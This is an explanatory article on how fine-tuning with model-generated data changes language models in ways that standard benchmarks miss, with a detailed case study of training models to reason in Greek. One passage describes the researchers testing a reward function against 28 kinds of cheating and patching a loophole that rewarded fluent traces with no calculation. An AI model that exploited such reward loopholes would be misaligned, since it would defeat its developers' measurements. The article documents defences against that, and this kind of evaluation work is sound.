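# Training effects that standard benchmarks do not show: finding out what fine-tuning on model-generated data changed

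## What fine-tuning can change and what a test suite records

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A phone company that wants a support assistant can take a general-purpose model and train it on a few thousand customer questions paired with good answers. Increasingly, another language model writes those answers. Developers usually judge the result by running the same benchmarks before and after training and comparing the scores. This comparison can miss changes that don't affect the score. For example, the model may answer in a different language, reason at greater length, pick up a stock phrase or handle misspelt questions better. Both the improvements and the losses matter to whoever decides whether to release the model.

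The reason lies in how the training works. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and for each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more probable. For a prompt x and an example answer consisting of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it lowers this quantity:

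loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The training loss is summed over every token in the answer, with no extra weight on the few that carry the refund period or the correct total. The model therefore also learns the examples' language, length, layout and verbal habits. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe all training after general pretraining as "structured intervention on model behavior". The intervention often changes more than the people who assembled the dataset intended.

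### Where model-generated data comes from

In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model. The term "model-generated data" is narrower and covers only training examples whose answers or reasoning a language model wrote. He judges that synthetic data has "largely won" over human writing for the question-and-answer examples used in fine-tuning. Synthetic datasets have also grown, from 52,000 prompts in Stanford Alpaca in 2023 to 1.2 million in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025.

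Much of this data comes from distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In everyday use, Lambert notes, the word covers any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs, which requires only the text. Distillation works well for measured skills. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that two older models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 800,000 prompts with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

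In self-distillation, a model trains on its own outputs instead of a separate teacher's, often using outputs it produced with extra help in the prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that chose the right software tool for a request in 42% of cases, and in every case when its prompt included a demonstration of a good response. Training moves the unaided model's probabilities towards those of the aided copy until the model no longer needs the help. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that needs less computation, in which the model receives the reference solution and rewrites it in its own style. One pass is enough and the task needs no checkable answer, but the rewriting can introduce errors.

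When answers can be checked, developers can also generate whole reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer, and keep only those that end correctly. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one such procedure. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a trace and an answer for every question in a training set. A script discards each trace whose answer differs from the known one. The original model trains on the remaining traces, and the improved version writes the next batch. When the model gets a question wrong, the prompt supplies the correct answer as a hint, the model writes reasoning that leads to it, and the training example omits the hint. With this procedure, a model of 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about thirty times its size. The Chinese company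 DeepSeek later used the same principle to build a set of roughly 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Zelikman and colleagues assume that traces with a correct final answer are better than traces without one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the filter checks only the final answer. A trace passes even if it is in the wrong language, is three times too long, or reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out. If many of the surviving traces share such a feature, the fine-tuned model will probably learn it.

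Which model wrote the text, and when, also matters. On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from an earlier version or another source. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token. A small model that trains on a larger model's solutions to algebra problems is learning from off-policy data. If the small model attempts the problems itself, and a grader marks each new attempt so that training makes good ones more likely, the data is on-policy. Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches.

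Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, count a student's own answers as off-policy if an earlier version of the student wrote them. By that standard, most of the data in the STaR loop is off-policy, even though the model is trained on its own output. Many researchers expect on-policy data to disturb a model's other abilities less than off-policy data does, but according to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), it was still unclear in September 2026 how much of the difference comes from the data source itself.

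### What a typical test suite contains

A test suite is a fixed set of benchmarks with fixed scoring, run on each new model. Shenfeld and colleagues used a suite typical of fine-tuning research. They measured forgetting by averaging their models' scores on six established benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The questions in such suites are mostly in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) lists MMLU, HellaSwag, the arithmetic test GSM8K and the large collection BIG-bench as English-only.

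The scoring tends to be narrow too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which awards a point if the answer agrees with a reference. Of the 445 benchmarks, 40.7% used only exact matching.

Test suites for the strongest models now rely less on short answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without an MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), probably in part because top models already score above 90 on it. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, describes an index of nine evaluations in which longer jobs, such as repairing code or completing office work with files and tools, carry more than half the weight.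 The index is still a single weighted average, and the company calls it "primarily text-based, English-language". The company tests other languages separately, with about 400 four-option questions in each and a script that extracts the chosen letter. A model could explain its answers to the Burmese questions entirely in English and lose no points, as long as the letter was correct and the script could extract it.

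There are many multilingual benchmarks, but they cover most languages thinly. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 of them, spanning 219 languages. It found that 36% of the languages appeared in only one benchmark, and that 56% of the material, counted by dataset and language, was translated. Translation is a weak substitute for local writing. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on translated benchmarks aligned with local people's judgements at 0.47, compared with 0.68 for locally made ones. Developers also haven't always used the benchmarks that exist. Of the models tested for *MultiLoKo* (2025), only Qwen2.5 72B had been released with scores on more than ten multilingual benchmarks.

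### Axes of variation, language switching and code-mixed input

An axis of variation is a way in which inputs or outputs can differ while the task stays the same. "Where is my parcel?" is the same request in Spanish, in bad spelling, or as the fifteenth message of a conversation, so language, spelling and conversation length are three axes. Robustness is how well a behaviour holds up when inputs change along an axis that should not matter. Which axes should not matter depends on the behaviour. For example, the customer's language should determine the language of the reply but should not affect the delivery date it gives. Bean and colleagues point out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set. The usual sample does not vary along most axes, since it consists of correctly spelt English questions in one-message conversations.

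Language switching means answering or reasoning, wholly or partly, in a language other than the one the user asked for or would expect. Many papers call it language confusion, a term they take from Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024). *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* distinguishes three levels of it. Given an Arabic prompt, a model may reply entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert single foreign words into otherwise Arabic sentences. Language fidelity measures the share of outputs in the right language under a stated threshold.

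Accuracy scores can miss changes in how a model writes its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, with rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace, which the accuracy curve did not show. For the successor model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the change made the model worse.

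Code-mixed input is a prompt in which a person mixes two or more languages, as many bilingual speakers do every day: "Mi order todavía no llega, can you check?" This mixing is not a fault. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) calls it "a pervasive phenomenon in multilingual communication". Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025) reviewed 327 studies in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* and concluded that most language models still struggle with mixed-language input.

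The two need separate treatment because a crude detector confuses them. Marchisio and colleagues reserve their term for erroneous output and exclude natural alternation between languages, citing Japanese users who write the English abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence. For the parcel question above, a reply in Spanish, in English or in the same mixture might each be fine, but a reply in Portuguese would not. Switching is a fault when it doesn't match what the user wanted, which the presence of two languages alone doesn't establish.

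### Three ways a suite misses a change

Suppose the phone company has fine-tuned its support model on replies from a larger model. Its test suite has 400 questions, 360 in English and 40 in Spanish, each with a short reference answer. The model scored 86% both before and after training. (The company and its figures are invented.) The model may still have changed in any of three ways that the suite does not detect.

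The suite may not include the kinds of input on which fine-tuning changed the model's behavior. Many of the company's customers write in a mixture of Spanish and English, and the fine-tuned model may understand them much better or much worse than before. No question in the suite mixes the two languages, so the score is 86% in either case.

The suite may include the right inputs but not score the relevant property of the output. Suppose the new model is asked in Spanish how long a refund takes, and it replies in English that it takes 14 days. The scoring script finds "14" and awards the point. The script would also miss an improvement if the old model had replied in English and the new one replied in Spanish. Shenfeld and colleagues observed a real case of this kind. Their aided model sometimes opened with phrases like "Based on the text...", and the student learned to do the same even when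 it was given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped this without reducing accuracy.

The suite may also record a change too small to tell from noise. If the new model gets four more of the Spanish billing questions wrong, the overall score falls by one point, and a small gain on the English questions can cancel that. Repeating the training with only the random seed changed might move the score by two points. This run-to-run noise can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports 7.7 points of it when fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help a reader judge such differences.

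It helps to know which of these is the cause, because some remedies are more expensive than others. If the suite doesn't score a property, the company may only need to apply a new scoring rule to outputs it has already saved. If the suite lacks the relevant inputs, the company needs new test prompts. If noise hides the change, the company needs more questions or repeated training runs, and a small team may not be able to afford the repeated runs.

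Searching for hidden changes takes less effort if the work is done in order. The first step is to read the training data and write down what it should change, for better and for worse. The second is to check whether the existing test suite could record each of those changes. Behaviors the suite doesn't score can then be measured directly, starting with language switching if users speak more than one language, and axes it leaves out need new prompts. The next step is to compare the model before and after training, alongside a control run, which is a training run that differs from the one under study in a single respect, so that an effect can be attributed to that difference. The search for unpredicted changes comes last, when the expected ones are known and can be set aside.

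## A worked case: training three model families to reason in Greek

Sophea AI, the laboratory of the Greek company Kiefer SA, builds language models for Greek speakers. In August 2026 two of its researchers, Kirouane and Petrocheilos, published an unusually complete account of a fine-tuning effect that did not show up in accuracy scores. They started with models that answered Greek questions well but reasoned mostly in English, and trained them to reason in Greek. The language of the reasoning matters to anyone who reads only Greek and wants to find the step where an answer went wrong.

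### Models, data and benchmark

The study used four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, and two generations of NVIDIA's Nemotron line, NemotronH and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. They have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use only 3.6 to 4.0 billion per token, so running them takes about the same amount of compute. Training different designs the same way helped the researchers distinguish effects of the data from quirks of one model. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones.

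The training set had 118,092 examples, of which 59,107 included a reasoning trace. The rest had answers without traces and came from an earlier Greek model's training data. They were added to keep the models able to answer directly, and about 9% of them were in English to limit forgetting.

The reasoning half was 98.5% synthetic. The researchers took questions and known answers from public English datasets and translated them into Greek. A commercial language model then solved each question in Greek. They used this method instead of translating existing traces because a model asked to translate a chain of reasoning tends to return a summary without the false starts. As in STaR, they kept only traces whose final answer matched the known one. Between 60% and 95% passed, depending on the source.

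The authors assembled a test of 5,156 questions in Greek: 1,345 arithmetic word problems, 3,267 commonsense questions and 544 logic puzzles. Some experiments used a shorter test of 1,000 questions from the same three areas.

### Accuracy and the seed rerun

For several weeks the project looked like a failure. On the shorter test, the untouched Qwen model scored 77.2, and the best of fifteen fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. The researchers blamed the training data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. They then trained one configuration three times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The researchers now recommend running this experiment first.

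That spread of 7.7 points was larger than any difference between datasets the authors had been trying to explain. The low score came mostly from logic, where that run scored 35.6 and the others 56.2 and 54.0. The same run also left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the others. By contrast, the typical trace was entirely Greek in all three runs, though the authors concede that a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. The length of the traces is better evidence of stability, since the median stayed between 132 and 152 words.

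The rerun changed how much the authors could claim about their data. They had rated traces for visible reasoning, such as trying an approach and then correcting it. A model trained on the 15,607 top-rated traces scored 69.5, one trained on 15,607 random traces scored 69.0, and one trained on all 62,562 scored 69.5. They conclude that selection has no effect, but by their own standard, a single run of each cannot rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

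One effect on accuracy did remain. Six Qwen versions trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine that were then also trained on the direct answers averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only version scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. The two groups also differed in their datasets, and the evidence is much weaker when comparing only models trained on the same dataset version (p = 0.125 instead of 0.0008). On Gpt-OSS, with one run of each kind, the run that included direct answers scored higher.

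### What changed in the traces

To measure language fidelity, Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed code and formulas from each trace and calculated what share of the remaining letters were Greek. A trace counted as Greek if the share was at least 90%. Before training, none of Qwen's 5,156 traces passed, and neither did any of Gpt-OSS's. After training, between 97.4% and 98.1% of the traces passed for each of the four models the company released.

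Before training, only 4.2% of the Qwen model's reasoning traces were purely English. A typical trace was about a third Greek by letter count, with English sentences connecting the Greek parts. Qwen switched language 16.4 times per 100 sentences, and Gpt-OSS switched 9.7 times. After training, both rates were zero.

Every question in this benchmark was in Greek, but the scorer checked only the final answer, so the scores did not show whether a model reasoned in Greek. A team worried about its English-only test suite might have added this test, seen the untrained Qwen model get 92.9% of the arithmetic right, and concluded that Greek users were well served. The team needed a rule to check the language of the reasoning more than it needed questions in another language.

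The training also changed how much the models cost to run. A Greek word takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one in these models, so a Greek trace must have less than half as many words to cost the same. Qwen's traces had been long, and they shortened enough to bring the median down from 1,788 tokens to 586. NemotronH's median changed little, from 681 to 638. Gpt-OSS's traces were already short, and its median rose from 396 to 640. For an operator paying by the token, the same training would cut costs by two thirds on Qwen and raise them by 60% on Gpt-OSS.

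The authors also argue that training taught the models to put effort where it was needed. They counted a trace as excessive if it was at least three times the median length for that question across all their models. The untrained Qwen model wrote excessive traces on 98.0% of easy questions and 98.4% of hard ones, while the fine-tuned versions did so on 0.2% to 12% of easy ones. This gap is partly due to the definition. Most of the models that set the median were fine-tuned and wrote short traces, so a model that writes several times as much will exceed the limit on almost every question, whether or not it can tell easy questions from hard ones.

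Grammar also improved, most in the models that had been weakest. A language model judged answers to 58 short writing tasks, and the number it rated grammatical rose from 13 to 27 for NemotronH, from 12 to 29 for Nemotron-3.5, from 32 to 40 for Gpt-OSS, and from 41 to 42 for Qwen, which was already the best. These counts are small and come from an automatic judge, but a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the gain.

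### The overcorrection and its repair

The first Qwen model was fine-tuned only on Greek reasoning traces. When given a Greek question and told to reason in English, it produced no English traces in 1,000 attempts, and rewording the instruction made no difference. Before fine-tuning, the model had followed the same instruction every time.

An ordinary check on English would have missed this, because the same fine-tuned model still reasoned in English 99.3% of the time when the question was in English. It had stopped responding to an instruction to reason in a different language from the question. A bilingual support desk might depend on that instruction if its customers write in Greek and its reviewer reads English.

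To fix the problem, the authors retrained on language-matched pairs. They paired each Greek question and its Greek trace with the English original and an English trace, and filtered out traces that drifted from one language into the other. A model that always wrote Greek would no longer fit the training data. The retrained Qwen model reasoned in Greek on 98.0% of Greek questions and in English on all 1,900 English ones.

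The repair worked less well for explicit instructions. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, the new Qwen model did so 44.8% of the time and the new Gpt-OSS model 62.5%. Neither Nemotron model ever did, although all four models had the same data and training method. The authors have no explanation. The repair may have made Gpt-OSS worse, because the version trained only on Greek traces had followed this instruction 95% of the time. The four models followed the opposite instruction, to reason in Greek about an English question, on 83.7% to 93.3% of attempts. That is probably an improvement, since the untrained Qwen model produced no Greek traces when told to reason in Greek, even about a Greek question.

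The model card for the Gpt-OSS release, Kiefer SA's *Sophea OSS v1*, gives the sentence to add to a prompt to change the reasoning language and reports how often it works. Few model cards include this information, and the Greek results suggest that a buyer cannot infer it from the training method or the model's default behavior. Measuring how often the sentence works takes about a thousand prompts in each direction.

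### The reinforcement learning stage

The released Qwen model still had three faults. It left out the requested answer line on 24.1% of Greek questions, let the answer spill into the reasoning trace on 3.5%, and failed to follow more than half of the instructions to reason in English. Fine-tuning on examples shows a model what to do but never penalises its own mistakes, so the authors added a stage of reinforcement learning on Qwen, with a reward that a script could calculate. They wrote down the criteria for success before training.

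The reward gave credit for a correct answer, for the requested answer line, and for finishing within the token limit. Some runs also rewarded reasoning in the right language and obeying an instruction to switch languages. Before training, the authors tested the reward against 28 kinds of cheating. An early draft had given full marks to a fluent Greek trace that contained no calculation, so they changed the rule to require at least one intermediate value other than the answer.

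They then trained four versions on the same 2,000 prompts, with the same seed but different rewards. One was a control that received random rewards, which earlier work had found can reproduce much of the apparent gain on models from this family. Random rewards did not do so here. The control still left out the answer line on 22.1% of questions and spilled the answer on 3.6%, compared with 2.5% and zero for the version trained with the basic reward. The other two versions left out the answer line on 5.6% and 2.8% of questions, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

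Compliance with language instructions improved less. When told to reason in English, the version rewarded for following such instructions did so on 53.9% of Greek questions, up from 44.8%. The authors had required a rise of at least 15 points, to 60% or more, to call the behaviour trainable, and they reported that the result fell short. Greek fidelity stayed at about 98% in every version, including the one with no reward for language, although in other studies reasoning has drifted back towards English under this kind of training.

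### How much accuracy the models lost

Kirouane and Petrocheilos begin by saying that on accuracy benchmarks "almost nothing happens". The comparison closest to that claim is between the untouched model and the best of fifteen noisy runs (76.5 against 77.2), and picking the best run makes the training look better than it was. But the four models released after the language-matched training each score below their own base model in all three areas of the full benchmark, as the authors acknowledge.

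| Model (before → after) | Arithmetic, % | Commonsense, % | Logic, % | No answer line: arithmetic, % | No answer line: commonsense, % | No answer line: logic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 92.9 → 83.3 | 82.4 → 75.8 | 42.6 → 37.3 | 3.3 → 18.2 | 0.5 → 22.9 | 0.2 → 46.3 |
| Gpt-OSS | 90.7 → 78.6 | 63.2 → 53.3 | 32.2 → 26.5 | 2.4 → 17.2 | 5.2 → 25.7 | 0.7 → 50.9 |
| NemotronH | 86.6 → 71.5 | 49.2 → 39.7 | 26.8 → 9.8 | 8.3 → 1.7 | 6.2 → 1.8 | 6.6 → 39.9 |
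| Nemotron-3.5 | 76.9 → 75.6 | 46.3 → 40.9 | 25.0 → 23.8 | 1.4 → 16.1 | 1.9 → 14.7 | 4.4 → 5.3 |

Much of Qwen's loss comes from formatting. Each prompt included an instruction to finish with a line stating the answer. If that line is missing, the scorer searches the rest of the text, where it is much less likely to find a correct answer. When only responses with that line are counted, the released Qwen model scored 95.8 in arithmetic, 78.8 in commonsense and 39.5 in logic, against 96.0, 82.8 and 42.7 for its base model. The arithmetic loss almost disappears, while losses of 4.0 points in commonsense and 3.2 in logic remain. Weighted by the number of questions in each area, the overall gap is about 3 points, down from 6.9.

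The reinforcement learning stage gives a second estimate. It nearly eliminated the missing answer lines, and Qwen's overall score rose from 73.7 to 77.2, still 3.4 points below the base model's 80.6. Both estimates could make the fine-tuned model look better than it is. The model may leave out the answer line most often on hard questions, which the adjusted comparison would then exclude. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers as well as correct format, so some of the gain may not come from fixing the format.

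Gpt-OSS shows a similar pattern. Before release, adding examples that ended with a properly formatted answer, 2% of the mix, had already cut the share of responses missing the answer line from 70% to 26%. On the responses that include the line, Kiefer SA reports scores of 94.4 in arithmetic, 58.2 in commonsense and 30.0 in logic. Arithmetic is above the base model's raw score, but commonsense is still 5.0 points below and logic is 2.2 points below.

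Missing answer lines cannot explain NemotronH's lower scores. Its arithmetic score fell by 15.1 points and its commonsense score by 9.5, even though it left out the answer line less often in both areas than before training. Only 1.7% of its arithmetic answers still lacked the line, so counting them all as correct would raise that score by less than two points. The authors say that NemotronH lost only 0.6 points by reasoning in Greek, but that figure belongs to an earlier version, trained before the language-matched pairs were introduced.

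The authors treat Qwen's 6.9-point loss as a single measurement within their 7.7-point band for run-to-run noise. That band is for the average of three areas, and logic accounts for nearly all of it. Without logic, the three seed runs average about 86.2, 85.3 and 87.6 across arithmetic and commonsense, a spread of 2.4 points. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the score for a single area can vary more than the average of two. Still, variation in logic scores is a poor reason to dismiss a 15-point fall in arithmetic. The agreement between models also suggests that the losses are not just noise, but it counts as four independent results rather than twelve, because one bad run can lower the scores in all three areas.

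There is some evidence that the models kept their commonsense knowledge. Twelve earlier versions showed a consistent 3.0-point loss, which became a 1.7-point gain when the models had to reply with a single letter. However, the loss still matters to someone who wants the reasoning as well as the answer, even if it appears only when the model reasons at length.

The authors also say that "nothing was forgotten", citing fourteen general benchmarks in Greek and English. The averages barely moved for Qwen and changed by less than four points in either direction for the other models. They were stable partly because gains and losses cancelled out. Averaging exam questions (MMLU) with sentence completion (HellaSwag) hid a fairly consistent shift. NemotronH fell from 69.9 to 60.5 on English MMLU but rose from 67.9 to 73.1 on HellaSwag. Gpt-OSS lost 10.1 points on Greek MMLU and gained 9.2 on Greek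 HellaSwag. All four models scored lower on English MMLU, though Qwen lost only 1.3 points.

Other studies make a modest loss of accuracy more plausible than no loss. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, had already concluded that controlling the reasoning language reduces accuracy. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, moved two models' reasoning from English into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Fine-tuning alone cut science scores by 4 to 11 points on one model and 25 to 34 on the other. Reinforcement learning afterwards brought both models back to their starting level or above in German and Italian, and recovered most of the loss in French and Spanish. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that then reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark, even when the question was in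 English. It roughly matched English-reasoning models on most English tests but scored lower on several Japanese ones, and Jinnai concludes that English reasoning remains stronger on raw capability.

The Greek study's main finding holds whether or not accuracy stayed level. The change from none of 5,156 traces to about 98% is far too large to be noise, and the accuracy score would not have shown it whether the true drop in accuracy was zero or five points. But a developer deciding whether to release one of these models should assume that it has lost some accuracy, by an amount that differs between models.

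### How far the result extends

This is one study of one language by one company, which also released the models. The three-seed rerun covers a single Qwen configuration, and the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Each reinforcement learning version had only one run. All the models are mixture-of-experts designs trained with LoRA, so the results may not carry over to dense models or to training that updates every weight.

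The fidelity figures also show only that the letters are Greek, not that the traces are readable. One annotator labelled the language of each sentence in about 150 traces, but nobody otherwise read the traces to see whether a Greek speaker could follow them. Even a readable trace may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The study also didn't try translating the finished English trace for the user, which would be cheaper.

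Whether the method works elsewhere probably depends on how much of the language the model already knows. Greek has its own open models and plenty of text. When Jinnai applied the Japanese training to a model without extra Japanese pretraining, only 3.1% of its traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. But in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) started from a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. After training, it reasoned in the user's language over 93% of the time across 60 of them, with what they describe as minimal loss in performance. Most of the languages with reasoning examples had fewer than 5,000 translated traces each. The remaining languages had no reasoning examples, and the model learned to reason in them from ordinary question-and-answer data and from its training in the other languages.

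## When model-generated data makes a model more robust

The Greek models probably became somewhat less accurate on questions they used to answer well, but training on model-generated data does not always have this effect. It often damages a model's other abilities less than training on human-written answers to the same questions does. Sometimes it also improves behaviour well outside the training examples, for instance by making a model better at refusing dangerous requests in languages that the training data did not include.

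A team can predict both damage and gains before it runs any tests. It can predict damage by measuring how probable the training answers already are under its model, and gains by looking for something the model does well under one condition and badly under another. If the phone company's assistant handles billing questions well in English but poorly in Spanish, training it on answers it wrote while it could see the English version has a good chance of narrowing the gap. An English test suite would show little of that improvement.

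### Why familiar text does less damage

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given model. For a text of N tokens, it is the exponential of the average training loss per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a training answer reads "Refunds take a fortnight", with one token per word, and the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The answer's perplexity is about 2.0, the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. If "fortnight" had a probability of 0.8, the answer's perplexity would be about 1.2. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability, so "fortnight", at 0.1, has a perplexity of 10.

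Improbable tokens cause larger updates. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the example token has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, but 0.9 for "fortnight", which has a probability of 0.1. The resulting update changes weights that the model also uses for arithmetic, programming and other tasks. An answer full of unexpected words changes those weights more, even if only the phrasing is unexpected.

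This explanation developed from two 2024 papers. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on sets of up to 1,000 problems, using either the human answers from each dataset or answers written by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Before training, Mistral solved 41.3% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Training on human-written algebra solutions lowered this to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%. GSM8K is in most English test suites, so an ordinary comparison would have shown the difference.

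The gain does not seem to come from GPT-4's answers being longer than the human ones. Mistral scored 30.2% on algebra after training on GPT-4's original answers, which averaged 327 tokens, but only 23.9% when the researchers asked GPT-4 for more detailed solutions, which averaged 452. The model-written answers also had much lower perplexity under the models being trained, and Ren and colleagues concluded that this familiarity was part of the reason they worked better. The effect was less consistent on Llama 2, which solved 36.0% of the GSM8K problems after algebra training on human answers and 35.0% after training on GPT-4's.

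GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than either student, so familiarity was not the only difference. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the stronger teacher by training Llama 2 7B on its own rewrites of the reference answers. For maths problems, a script kept the original whenever the rewrite reached a different final answer.

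Their results also show that knowledge benchmarks can miss both a collapse in helpfulness and the fact that rewriting the training answers prevented it. Before training, GPT-4 as judge preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model on 66.0% of everyday requests. That share fell to 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, but was 66.7% after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 99.8% to 82.1% with the original answers and to 87.1% with the rewritten ones. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and three similar tests hardly moved under either kind of training.

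### Imitating the effect without generated data

Wu and colleagues tested the perplexity explanation more directly. They fine-tuned models on one task, either short Python problems or competition maths, and measured the effect on four others, including arithmetic, science questions and database queries. The training answers came from people, from the model rephrasing the human answers, or from the model alone. For the model's own answers, the researchers sampled 32 attempts at each problem and kept the correct ones.

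They also tried a fourth method that needed no generated text. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model over the human answers and excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) from the training loss. This masked about 20% to 24% of the tokens. If improbable tokens cause the damage, masking them should protect the model about as well as training on its own answers. The results for Llama 3 8B were close to that prediction. The changes below are relative to the model's score before fine-tuning.

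| Training answers | Perplexity (Python) | Python after Python training, % | Other tasks, % | Perplexity (maths) | Maths after maths training, % | Other tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.83 | −2.2 | −34.7 | 2.45 | −17.8 | −14.1 |
| Rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −9.6 | −5.3 | 2.11 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Model's own | 1.16 | +1.6 | +3.1 | 1.34 | +9.6 | +0.3 |
| Human-written, masked | – | +3.2 | −0.2 | – | +6.4 | −0.3 |

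Training on human-written Python lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 18.5%, while training on its own answers raised it to 78.4%. All five tasks are standard English benchmarks, so an ordinary benchmark suite would have shown both changes. Masking took under five minutes of computing time on the Python data, while generating and filtering the model's own answers took 17 hours.

A further experiment on the smaller Gemma 2 2B complicates the explanation. Training on human-written Python answers lowered its scores on the other tasks by 38.2%, and masking the least probable quarter of tokens prevented the drop entirely. But masking a random quarter reduced the drop to 8.6%, and masking the most probable quarter, which left every surprising token in the training data, reduced it to 7.9%. So most of the protection here came from training on fewer tokens of any kind. There is still some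 evidence that surprising tokens do more harm than others, because masking only those with a perplexity above 1,000, about 6% of the total, reduced the drop to 2.9%, compared with 8.6% for a random quarter.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters even more. When Wu and colleagues lowered it from 2×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, the loss from training Llama 3 on human-written Python shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and the Python score rose by 1.3%. Masking still did slightly better at that setting. A team that tunes its learning rate carefully should therefore expect a much smaller advantage from model-written answers than the table suggests. The exact figures are also uncertain, since the paper gives three different values (21.8%, 25.2% and 15.5%) for Gemma's loss on Python itself under the same standard training.

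Smaller updates only partly explain the protection. On Gemma, training on human answers and on rephrased answers moved the weights almost the same distance (5.69 and 5.78), but scores on other tasks fell by 38.2% with the human answers and 3.2% with the rephrased ones. On Llama 3, one combination of standard techniques for limiting overfitting kept the weight change as small as masking did, yet scores on other tasks still fell by 11.2%. The direction of the weight change evidently matters as well as its size.

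### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Masking improbable tokens can prevent a model from learning new information. If a company has just changed its refund period from 30 days to 14, the model will give "14" a low probability, and masking would remove the token that states the new period. Using the model's own answers has a similar limit, because the model can only supply correct answers to questions it sometimes gets right.

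Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B simple questions such as "What is the capital of France?" many times and sorted them by how often the model was right. They then trained it on 8,000 facts it always answered correctly and 8,000 it never did, and tested it on other facts it had always answered correctly. Test accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training data contained only facts the model already knew, accuracy held steady.

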